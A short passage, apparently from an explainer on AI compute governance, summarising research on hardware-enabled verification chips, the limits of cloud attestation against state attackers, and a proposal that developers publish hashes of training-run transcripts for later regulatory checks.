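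*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips with built-in verification. If such chips are scarce, governments could use them only to test finished models, leaving the training unchecked. Ordinary secure chips aren't ready for this role either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation cloud companies sell and attestation that could withstand attacks by a state with physical access to the chips.

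Developers could start keeping the necessary records before governments agree on verification rules. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs. This wouldn't rule out secret runs, but it would stop a developer from changing the record of a declared run before a regulator checks it.
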